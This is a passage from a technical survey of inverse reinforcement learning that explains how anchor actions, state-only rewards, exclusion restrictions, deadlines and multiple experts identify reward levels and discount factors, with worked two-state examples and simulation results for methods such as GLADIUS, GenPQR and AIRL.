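where π_Q is the softmax of Q, and the indicator 1[a = a_s] equals one for anchor observations and zero for the rest. The first term fits the choice frequencies and so determines the gaps. The expression in braces determines the levels. When ζ predicts the mean of V(s') correctly, the subtracted term equals the unwanted variance on average, leaving only the squared error in the equation.

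The algorithm alternates between improving ζ(s,a), its estimate of the expected next-state value, and adjusting Q to reduce the whole loss. It never estimates the transition law. At the end, Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a) gives the reward of every action. If transitions are deterministic, ζ is unnecessary, and the algorithm needs only the network for Q.

Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q falls as 1/√N with the number of observations N and, at best, as T^(−1/4) with the number of gradient steps T. They average the error over the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there. The proof requires that the network can represent the true Q function and that small changes in its weights can change its output at each sampled point independently of the others. The second condition requires at least as many weights as there are distinct sampled points.

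The test of GLADIUS used simulated buses with mileages from 1 to 20. Keeping an engine costs an amount equal to its mileage and adds 1 to 4 to the mileage with equal probability, while replacing it costs 5. The discount factor is 0.95, and each bus runs for 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, weighted by how often the expert meets each situation. The first method is Rust's original one, which solves the Bellman equation for each trial reward and had the advantage of knowing the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. SAmQ, an earlier method, groups similar states.

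| Buses | Rust's method | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 80.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 72.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | out of memory | 46.45% |

GLADIUS, which uses a flexible network, surprisingly beats Rust's method, which is given the right formula. Much of the reason is that the comparison gives more weight to frequently visited states. In the results for 1,000 buses, 7,994 of the 11,324 decisions to keep an engine occur at mileage 1, where GLADIUS estimates the reward as −1.000 and Rust's method as −1.012. GLADIUS is off by 3.3% at mileage 2 and by 6.4% at mileage 10, which never occurs in those data, while Rust's method is off by 1.2% at both. Rust's method is therefore safer for rarely visited states, provided that the assumed formula is right.

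Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant variables to the state, each a random whole number between −10 and 10. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% for two such variables to 11.35% for 100. Methods that list every state could not run. The convergence proof doesn't cover the largest of these tests, because the networks had two hidden layers of only ten units each, which gave them far fewer weights than the data had distinct states.

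The simulations are a weak test of the correction for double sampling. The anchor action is replacement, which makes the next mileage certain, so the squared difference has almost no variance to correct. The prediction ζ still matters for calculating the reward of keeping an engine, because the next mileage is then random.

### DeepPQR and GenPQR

Another way to avoid double sampling is to solve the anchor equation in rounds. Each round computes the targets g(s) + γV(s') from the previous round's estimate of V, holds them fixed, and fits a new function to them by ordinary regression. As Rawat and Rust explain, the variance of the targets then doesn't depend on the function being fitted, so it can't distort the fit.

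Geng, Nassif and colleagues used this approach for DeepPQR, the method of *Deep PQR* (2020). The letters stand for policy, Q and reward, the order in which it estimates them:

1. It estimates the expert's policy with any suitable method.
2. It selects the transitions in which the expert took the anchor, and estimates the anchor's Q value in rounds.
3. It adds the gaps from the estimated policy to get the Q values of the other actions.
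4. It runs another regression to predict the next state's value, and subtracts the discounted prediction from Q to get the reward.

The second step ignores every observation in which the expert did something else. GenPQR, the method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, uses all of them. It treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as if it were a reward, and estimates the value W(s,a) of taking action a once and then following the reference policy μ. The true reward is then

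r(s,a) = W(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s) W(s,a') + g(s).

W is an action-value function, but it isn't the expert's Q function. The expert's is Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), where V(s) = −Σ μ(a|s) W(s,a). In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, W(A,stay) is −16.09 and Q(A,stay) is 14.48.

Using all observations helps when a network can learn from other actions what is likely to follow the anchor, but anchor data are still needed. GenPQR's error bound grows with the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s), which is how much more often the reference policy takes an action than the expert does. In the example, this ratio is 5 if the anchor is staying, 10 if it is moving, and 1 if the known reward is an average over the expert's own policy. The action whose reward the researcher knows best may therefore be a statistically poor anchor if the expert rarely takes it.

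### How the methods compare in simulations

The experiments with GenPQR use an environment adapted from the DeepPQR work, with five continuous state variables, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and trajectories of ten steps. The anchor's reward really is zero. Both methods start from the same estimated policy, and the table gives the mean squared error of the reward over 100 repetitions:

| Trajectories | Anchor observations | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
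|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over DeepPQR when anchor observations are scarce, but the advantage shrinks as they become plentiful. In a test with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

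The error also depends on how the policy is estimated. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with a policy from plain behaviour cloning and 0.63 with one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish it from the expert. DeepPQR's error was 0.79, and using log π as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

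Another experiment, with 20 actions, combined two datasets. The first contained 2,500 trajectories of behaviour without rewards, and the second recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. GenPQR estimated the average reward in each state from the second dataset and used it in place of the anchor. With 100 trajectories in the second dataset, the error was 0.452, about the same as GenPQR's 0.443 with the true anchor and no second dataset. With 5,000 trajectories, the error fell to 0.210 and was lower than with the anchor in all 100 repetitions. DeepPQR's error was 2.253. With the exact policy and the exact average rewards, GenPQR's error was 0.097, so estimating them accounted for about half of the 0.210.

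None of the experiments with GLADIUS, DeepPQR or GenPQR tested a method with a wrong anchor. They show how well each method solves the anchor equation, but a method given a wrong anchor would solve the wrong equation just as precisely. The confidence intervals in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* also take the normalization as given. They cover sampling error in quantities calculated from the normalized reward, so they don't widen when the anchor is doubtful.

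The GenPQR experiments also measured errors in the reward, not in Q, and estimating Q takes more rounds. The neural-network version ran eight rounds starting from zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, that leaves 0.9⁸, or 43%, of a constant level missing. Most of this error cancels in the reward, which depends on differences between actions in the same state, but it remains in V. In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, eight exact rounds give V(A) = 9.17 instead of 16.09. Getting within 1% takes 44 rounds, or 459 with a discount factor of 0.99.

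## Restricting the form of the reward

To use an anchor action, a researcher has to know that action's reward in every state. For many tasks nobody knows any of these rewards, but a researcher may know what the reward depends on. For instance, someone walking through a park may enjoy some places more than others but not care which way they turn next. An assumption like this can fix the levels of the Q function without specifying any reward values. Unlike an anchor, it can conflict with the data.

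### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose every action in a state has the same unknown reward r(s). The reward then cancels when we compare two actions, and the gap between them depends only on where they lead:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = γ ( E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,b] )

For a softmax expert, the choice frequencies give the left-hand side. Each gap therefore measures a difference in value between next states.

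The expert in the example moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9. If the reward depends only on the state, the gap in each state equals 0.9 (V(B) − V(A)). The gap in A is 1.386, which gives V(B) − V(A) = 1.540, but the gap in B is 2.197, which gives V(B) − V(A) = 2.441. These values contradict each other, so no state-only reward explains this expert. Because the two states offer the same two destinations, an expert with a state-only reward would choose B equally often from either.

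Changing the discount factor or the temperature shared by A and B doesn't remove the conflict, because it multiplies both differences by the same factor. The conflict would disappear if the temperature in B were 0.63 times the temperature in A. The test therefore rejects the combination of a state-only reward and a constant temperature, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

If the expert stayed in B only 80% of the time, both states would give 1.540 and the restriction would hold. Setting r(A) to zero then gives r(B) = 1.540 and these Q values:

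| State | Q(stay) | Q(move) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14.48 | 15.87 |
| B | 17.41 | 16.03 |

Setting r(A) to zero is arbitrary, because adding a constant k to every reward raises every Q value by k/(1 − γ), or 10k here, without changing behaviour. The constant matters when someone needs the total value itself. If the task can end and the reward is known to be zero afterwards, that zero fixes the constant.

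Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a state-only reward exists if and only if some function V satisfies the gap equation for every state and pair of actions. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) independent gaps but only n − 1 differences in V to fit them, so the data must satisfy at least n(k − 2) + 1 restrictions. That is one restriction in the example and 201 with 100 states and four actions.

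With limited data, sampling error can hide a conflict. After 100 visits to each state, frequencies of 80% and 90% differ by 1.98 standard errors, which is barely significant at the 5% level. After 1,000 visits to each, they differ by 6.3 standard errors.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the expert chooses B 80% of the time from both states, but receives the reward for arriving in a state rather than for being in it when choosing. Then the two actions that lead to B have the same Q value, as do the two that lead to A, so V(A) = V(B). This model fits the frequencies as well as the state-only reward, under which V(B) is 1.540 higher than V(A). A researcher has to decide on other grounds whether the expert receives the reward on arrival or when choosing.

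### Which transitions fix the levels

Even if the reward does depend only on the state, this restriction may not fully determine it. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, depending on the action. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X also counts as linked to Z. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if all states are linked to each other.

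To prove this, suppose two state-only rewards r and r̃ both fit the expert. They can differ only by potential shaping, where c(s) is the difference between their Q values in s:

r̃(s) − r(s) = c(s) − γ c(s')

Here s' is the state that follows s under the chosen action. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so c(s') can't either, and all the states that can follow s have the same c. If all states are linked, c is the same everywhere, so the rewards differ by the constant (1 − γ)c and the Q functions differ by c.

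In the example, A can lead to A or B, so the two states are linked. The condition fails for a worker who makes one decision every morning and one every evening. Mornings always lead to evenings and evenings to mornings, so no morning state is linked to an evening state. With γ = 0.9, we can add 1 to every evening reward and subtract 0.9 from every morning reward without changing the worker's behaviour. This raises all the evening Q values by 1 and leaves the morning ones the same.

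Random transitions require more variety in the actions. Suppose one action leads to X and the other leads to Y or Z with equal probability. The gap then determines only the difference between V(X) and the average of V(Y) and V(Z). Raising V(Y) by 1 and lowering V(Z) by 1 leaves the gap unchanged, even though all three states are linked by a state they can all follow. Cao and colleagues show that linked states are still enough if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. In general, the levels are identified up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only functions c for which E[c(s')] does not depend on the action in any state.

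A variable that the expert can't influence always violates this condition. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) calls such variables exogenous and gives weather, customer demand and stock market movements as examples. If c depends only on the weather, every action leads to the same expected c tomorrow. We can't learn how much a farmer enjoys sunshine from how they farm, because none of their choices brings more of it. The levels become identifiable again if we can assume that the reward doesn't depend on the weather.

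### Experts with a deadline

A reward that may depend on the action can also be identified if it doesn't change over time and the expert faces a known deadline. Suppose the original expert, who gets 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, has two decisions left. At the last decision there are no future rewards, so the gaps, 0 in A and 1 in B, are differences in immediate reward. The expert moves out of A 50% of the time. One decision earlier, it moves out 63.6% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.558. The reward hasn't changed, so the increase must come from future rewards, and B must be worth 0.558/0.9 = 0.620 more than A at the last decision. This difference and the two reward gaps identify all four rewards up to a constant.

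*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) determines when such a restriction makes the reward identifiable for softmax experts in deterministic environments. In this setting, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the data determine the difference in total reward between any two trajectories with the same start. Recovering the individual rewards from these differences requires enough different trajectories.

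Their condition uses a graph with a point for every state–action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant for some deadline if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The example of the worker with morning and evening decisions fails here too, because every cycle has an even length. One action that keeps the agent in the same state is enough to satisfy the condition, so Kim and colleagues (2021) advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mice stand still.

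A deadline of 2T₀ steps is long enough if all pairs can be reached in exactly T₀ steps from one starting pair. This bound can be longer than necessary. In the two-state example, it gives four steps, but two decisions are enough. An algorithm can check the cycle condition in time proportional to the number of arrows.

Random transitions can make even the totals unidentifiable. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, an expert with a state-only reward chooses at random, however much it prefers one state. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions when the actions are varied enough and the reward at the deadline is known. In practice, the researcher must also know how much time the expert thought was left at each decision.

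### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only restriction into a method known as AIRL. It trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

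D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / ( exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s) ),

where π is the current policy and

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The functions g and h are trainable, and are meant to become the reward and the state value. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the policy to collect transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D is high for the expert's transitions and low for the policy's.
3. Improve the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

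The reward in the last step simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus its own entropy, as a softmax expert would.

At the exact optimum, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can't tell them apart, so D = 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so f equals log π(a|s), the soft advantage. As Kang points out, this is no more information than the Hotz–Miller inversion extracts from choice frequencies. The levels come from the form of f. If the true reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), and therefore

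g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

If we define c = h − V, this becomes the equation from the proof above, with g in place of r̃. If all states are linked, c is constant, so h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c. The expert's Q function is then g(s) + γh(s'), up to the same constant.

Kang explains why this result needs all of its conditions:

- **State-only rewards.** If g may depend on the action, potential shaping leaves the levels free again, because g can offset any choice of h.
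- **Deterministic transitions.** The expert's log π(a|s) doesn't depend on which next state happens to follow, but f does. Suppose trying to stay in A leads to A or B at random. An exact fit then requires h(A) = h(B), which makes f the same for staying and moving, although the expert chooses them 20% and 80% of the time. Replacing h(s') with its expected value removes this obstacle, but the actions must still be varied enough to fix the levels.
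- **Linked states.** Otherwise h can be too high by one constant in the evening states and by another in the morning states.
- **An exact optimum.** Before the policy matches the expert, the best unrestricted f is the expert's log π(a|s) plus the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits the state than the policy does. A state that the expert visits twice as often gets an f that is 0.69 too high for every action. The gaps are right, but the levels partly reflect the policy's shortcomings.

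Fu and colleagues' original definition of linked states doesn't specify whether different actions must lead to the two states, which matters when transitions are random. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the original condition holds but AIRL fails, and proposes a condition on the rank of a transition matrix instead. The condition on E[c(s')] is safer for checking a discounted problem because it is necessary and sufficient.

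Fu and colleagues tested the restriction on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward depended only on the state. State-only AIRL recovered that reward up to a constant. The version with action-dependent rewards recovered a shaped advantage, and an agent trained on it under new transitions did only slightly better than random. In another test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and retrained it. The robot scored 130.3 with the state-only AIRL reward and 315.5 with the true reward, while a policy that imitated the original robot scored −58.8.

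The restriction can also make results worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task with no change of environment, the score fell from 1,839.8 with action-dependent rewards to 891.9 with state-only rewards. In the two-state example, the restriction causes errors when no state-only reward can explain the expert's behavior. If the data contain equally many visits to A and B, the most likely state-only model chooses B 85% of the time from both states, while the expert chooses it 80% of the time from one and 90% from the other. The fitted values look as precise as correct ones, so a researcher has to compare predicted and observed frequencies to notice the error.

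### Rewards built from known features

Between a state-only reward and an unrestricted one lies a weighted sum of known features, w·f(s,a), with unknown weights w. (Here f(s,a) is the list of features, not AIRL's f.) Setting it equal to the implied reward gives one linear equation for each state and action:

w·f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

The unknowns are the weights and the state values. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for such systems with two experts, and the same reasoning applies to one. If no feature is redundant, the solution is unique unless some combination of features is a potential-shaping term. If the only such combinations are constants, everything except the constant is identified.

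Suppose the expert with frequencies of 80% and 90% gets w₁ for being in B and w₂ for staying in either state. The gap in A is then 0.9 (V(B) − V(A)) − w₂ = 1.386, and the gap in B is 0.9 (V(B) − V(A)) + w₂ = 2.197. These equations give w₂ = 0.41 and V(B) − V(A) = 1.99, and the remaining equations give w₁ = 1.70. The constant is also identified, because neither feature applies to moving out of A, so the choice of features implicitly sets that reward to a known value, zero. The model has four equations and four unknowns, so it fits any choice frequencies and we can't test it.

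Other features that look just as reasonable don't make the reward identifiable. If the features are being in B and arriving in B, a reward of 1 for the first and −0.9 for the second is pure potential shaping, so no amount of data can determine the weights. A robot designer who includes both the distance to a goal and the progress made towards it has the same problem.

### Exclusion restrictions

Economists often assume that two particular choices have the same reward, without saying what it is. This is an exclusion restriction, because it excludes whatever distinguishes the choices from the reward. A state-only reward amounts to one such restriction for every pair of actions in every state. With a known discount factor, each restriction gives one linear equation for the levels, so fixing n levels up to a constant takes n − 1 independent restrictions. In the example one is enough, but the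 answer depends on which one we choose:

| Choices assumed to have the same reward | V(B) − V(A) |
|---|---|
| Staying in A and moving out of A | 1.54 |
| Staying in B and moving out of B | 2.44 |
| Moving out of A and moving out of B | 1.09 |
| Staying in A and staying in B | −15.04 |

Any one of these assumptions fits the data perfectly. Only a second restriction makes a test possible.

### Identifying the discount factor

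If an anchor already fixes the levels, an exclusion restriction can help identify the discount factor instead. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) assume that a reference action has a reward of zero in every state. For any trial discount factor, the anchor equation then gives a full set of state values, and hence rewards. An exclusion restriction requires two of these rewards to be equal, so it rules out every discount factor for which they differ.

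Take the original expert again, now without a deadline, who moves out of A 66.5% of the time and stays in B 84.4% of the time. Suppose we know that moving has a reward of zero in both states. The anchor equations are V(A) = 0.408 + γV(B) and V(B) = 1.856 + γV(A), so V(B) − V(A) = 1.448/(1 + γ). Suppose we also know that staying in A has the same reward as moving. The gap in A, which is 0.686, must then come entirely from the future:

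0.686 = 1.448 γ/(1 + γ)

The solution is γ = 0.9, the true discount factor. It is the only solution, because the right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to 0.724 as γ goes from 0 to 1. For the expert with frequencies of 80% and 90%, the gap is 1.386 but the right-hand side never exceeds 1.04, so no discount factor fits and we can reject the assumptions.

The estimate needs a lot of data. With 100 visits to each state, its standard error is about 0.5, which is too large to be useful when the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 visits to each state, the standard error is about 0.05.

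In general, an exclusion restriction doesn't single out one discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct a three-state example in which both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. A small response to a change in future prospects may mean that the expert cares little about the future, or that the expert is patient and the change matters little in the long run. Abbring and Daljord also prove that under mild conditions only finitely many discount factors fit, except that infinitely many may accumulate near 1.

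The discount factor is uniquely determined in renewal problems such as engine replacement, where the reference action resets the state. If running a bus costs the same at two mileages, the discount factor is the difference between the two mileages in the log odds of keeping the engine, divided by the difference in the expected value of −log π(replace) next month. Abbring and Daljord call the assumption of equal running costs questionable for Rust's buses.

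They find more plausible restrictions in studies of prices and reward programmes. Under one US prescription drug plan, patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and 100% after that. Two patients below the limit pay the same price today, but the one closer to it is more likely to pay the full price soon. If that patient already buys less, the difference shows concern for the future. Similarly, drivers who collect points at a petrol station buy more often as they approach a reward, although the points don't change what they get from today's purchase.

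A false restriction may still have a solution, and the estimated discount factor and rewards are then wrong but fit the choices perfectly. Present-biased experts, who give extra weight to the current period, have two discount parameters instead of one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

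## Observing more than one environment, discount factor or expert

Instead of relying on an exclusion restriction, a researcher can observe more behaviour. Two sets of demonstrations generated under the same reward, but with different discount factors or in different environments, can together identify the levels.

### Why a second agent helps

A change in levels leaves behaviour unchanged only because two effects cancel. If B becomes worth 5 more and the reward for moving from A to B falls by 4.5, an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 still makes that move just as often. An agent with a different discount factor weighs the two changes differently, so they don't cancel.

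The expert with γ = 0.9 moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. Two of the Q functions that fit this behaviour are log π and log π with 5 added in B. A second agent has the same reward as the expert but γ = 0, so it considers only the immediate reward. It would move out of A 80% of the time if the first Q function were correct, and 4% of the time if the second were. If it actually moves 59.9% of the time, both Q functions are wrong.

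The log-odds of 59.9% are 0.401, so moving out of A has a reward 0.401 higher than staying. The patient expert's gap in A contains the same reward difference plus a discounted difference in state values:

1.386 = 0.401 + 0.9 (V(B) − V(A))

B is therefore worth 1.094 more than A, and only a common constant stays open.

Behaviour in B provides a check on the assumptions. The patient expert's gap there is 2.197, of which 0.985 comes from future value, so the remaining 1.212 must be a difference in immediate reward. If the assumptions hold, the impatient agent must therefore stay in B 77.1% of the time.

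These are the rewards we got earlier by assuming that moving has a reward of zero in both states. If we instead assume that staying has a reward of zero, we predict that the impatient agent stays in A about once in three million visits.

Changing the environment can give us the same information as observing the impatient agent. Suppose we watch the patient expert again while the door between A and B is jammed, so that trying to move earns its usual reward but leaves the expert in the same state. The action no longer affects the future, so the expert chooses each action as often as the impatient agent does.

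### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two softmax agents who share a reward but differ in discount factor, transition law or both. Each agent's choices leave one free value per state. The two agents' implied rewards must agree for every state and action, which gives

V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[V₂(s')] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

The right-hand side is known, and the unknowns are the two sets of state values, V₁ and V₂. If adding constants to V₁ and V₂ is the only way to change them without changing the left-hand side, then either the reward is identified up to a constant or no reward fits both problems. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems value-distinguishing.

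Rolland and colleagues turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two settings, and they stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For K experts, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank Kn − 1. The two-state example has four equations for four unknown state values and a rank of 3, so one equation is left over, and it is the check in B.

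When only the discount factor differs, the condition doesn't depend on the two discount factors and reduces to the earlier condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. The example of the worker who alternates between mornings and evenings therefore fails this condition too, however many colleagues with other discount factors we observe.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, using exact policies to avoid sampling error. Fitting a reward to the policy for γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy from each of six starting points but did not recover the true reward. Adding the policy for γ = 0.25 recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

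Rolland and colleagues checked their condition before recovering any rewards. It held for all 100 of their random problems with 18 states, and for a 100-cell grid in which the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The recovered rewards matched the true ones up to a constant, even though the true rewards depended on the action as well as the cell.

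The theorem requires softmax experts, because with optimal experts each new environment adds only inequalities. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with that of Amin and colleagues (2017), where a researcher who can choose the environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and a constant.

### Settings that differ too little

Because data contain errors, a pair of settings can pass the rank test and still be useless in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which has a reward of 1. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in the worse state increases the probability of staying there by a small amount β.

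The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, an expert with the true reward avoids that action 50.2% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward avoids it 49.8% of the time. A researcher could easily recover the reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment, where the agent can wait in the worse state or leave it for good, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses 4.81 in discounted reward and entropy. (The paper prints a slightly different law for the third environment, under which the loss would be about 1.1.)

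Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each setting has its own set of reward changes that do not affect the expert's behaviour there. Constant changes belong to both sets. Once we remove them, each set in the two-state example is a line, and the angle between the lines measures how different the settings are. In larger problems the measure is the second principal angle, which is the smallest angle between the two sets after removing the constant direction they always share.

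The next table applies this to the example, pairing the patient expert with agents who have the same reward and various discount factors. The last column gives the standard error of the estimate of V(B) − V(A) when each agent visits each state 100 times. The true value of V(B) − V(A) is 1.09.

| Other agent's γ | Moves out of A | Stays in B | Angle | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 77.1% | 42° | 0.28 |
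| 0.5 | 71.5% | 85.0% | 15° | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 78.0% | 88.9% | 3.3° | 2.5 |
| 0.89 | 79.8% | 89.9% | 0.3° | 26 |

All four agents satisfy the rank condition. But the agent with γ = 0.89 behaves so much like the patient expert that we would need over 8,000 times as many visits to do as well as with the γ = 0 agent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are nearly optimal under the recovered reward, an agent trained on it does nearly as well as possible under any transition law. Their bound on the loss is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second principal angle, so halving a small angle quadruples the bound. The other constants are also huge; with γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound covers the worst case, and they do not determine how far it can be tightened.

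Their experiments used a grid on which wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Each gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. When the winds were stronger, the two environments differed more and the recovered reward was closer to the true one. That reward also worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped.

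### Estimated transition laws

The rank test can also be passed wrongly when we have to estimate the transition laws. Two experts in the same environment, with the same discount factor, reveal no more than one expert does. But if we estimate the transition law separately from each expert's data, the two estimates will differ slightly, and that difference alone can make the stacked matrix pass the test.

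Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. They compute the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from failing the test. The true matrix is certain to pass if this value exceeds

ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by how much the error can stretch a vector. In the example, the singular value is 0.81 when the other agent has γ = 0, which tolerates an ε of up to 0.45. When that agent has γ = 0.89, the singular value is 0.0075 and the largest tolerable ε is 0.004. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so verifying the second case takes roughly 10,000 times as many observed transitions.

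### Choosing which environments to observe

A researcher who can change the environment can look for changes that reveal more about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who picks environments from a fixed list and requests an expert demonstration in each. The method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how sensitive the expert's behaviour in each environment would be to the remaining errors in the reward, and requests a demonstration where that sensitivity is greatest.

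They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three rewarded goals. Without the initial cycle, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. The proofs require the cycle, and with it the method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without it.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward. The jammed door is similarly informative because the expert's choices reveal immediate rewards when actions can't change the future.

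Villin and colleagues assume that the temperature is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also prove that if behaviour in a new environment depends on a reward difference that none of the available environments reveals, the resulting error remains however many demonstrations the learner requests.

### Variables that no expert can influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, even if that part evolves differently for each expert. For example, a bonus for sunny days would be worth different amounts to farmers in wet and dry regions, but it would not change how any of them farm, so the difference in reward level between sunny and rainy states cannot be identified from their behavior.

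The missing levels don't matter if the agent can't control the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for such cases. If observing an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward, then every reward that fits the existing experts gives the right policy there. In a grid with four wind directions and 400 states, they never identified the reward, but four experts who faced different winds were enough to predict behaviour under other wind distributions. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the uncontrolled variable can take.

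Their other example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of that choice. With 400 states and two experts, the matrix had a rank of 552, below the required 799. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment identified it exactly, including the constant. This works because no weighted sum of those three features equals a bonus that depends only on productivity.

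### Different rewards or different patience

All these results assume that the experts share one reward and that the researcher knows their discount factors. The check in B can miss a failure of either assumption. Suppose the agent we took to be fully impatient actually has γ = 0.5, so it moves out of A 71.5% of the time and stays in B 85.0% of the time. Assuming γ = 0, we would calculate that B is worth 0.52 more than A, instead of 1.09. We would still predict exactly the right rate of staying in B, 85.0%, so the check would not reveal the error.

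An agent with γ = 0 who gets an extra reward of 0.52 for every choice that leads to B would produce the same frequencies, so a difference in rewards can be mistaken for a difference in discount factors.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but whose discount factors are unknown. They give the example of intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds, perhaps because some teams put more weight on immediate changes. They show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that fits all the experts, or there may be a single reward, unique up to a constant, that fits them all but is incorrect.

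Adding experts makes it less likely that wrong discount factors will be consistent with some reward. With n states and k actions, each expert adds nk equations but only n unknown state values and one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues tested this on three small simulated tasks with rewards that depended only on the state reached, searching a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors were consistent with any reward. They repeated one task with two experts, and there every pair of discount factors was consistent with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks. These tests used exact policies, and they note that real data requires an error tolerance, which allows more solutions.

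Maximum likelihood is a risky way to estimate the discount factors and the reward together. A common version weights the log-probability of each choice by the discount factor γ raised to the time step. Log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ can improve the score without improving the fit. Yao and colleagues show that the best-scoring solution may not reproduce the experts' policies. They instead search over sets of discount factors and test whether any reward can explain the experts' policies under each set.

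For optimal experts, one approach is to look for a reward that separates the experts' policies as clearly as possible. On one task, this gave estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the experts correctly by patience but didn't match the true values.

### Demonstrators with known shortcomings

Demonstrators may also differ in skill. Suppose an optimal expert moves in A and stays in B, and we know that V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. Q(A,stay) can then be anything up to 9. Suppose also that a novice never leaves A, and an instructor tells us that the novice's total reward is within 2 of the best possible. That total is ten times the reward for staying in A and must be at least 7, so the reward for staying is at least 0.7. Q(A,stay) therefore lies between 8.8 and 9.

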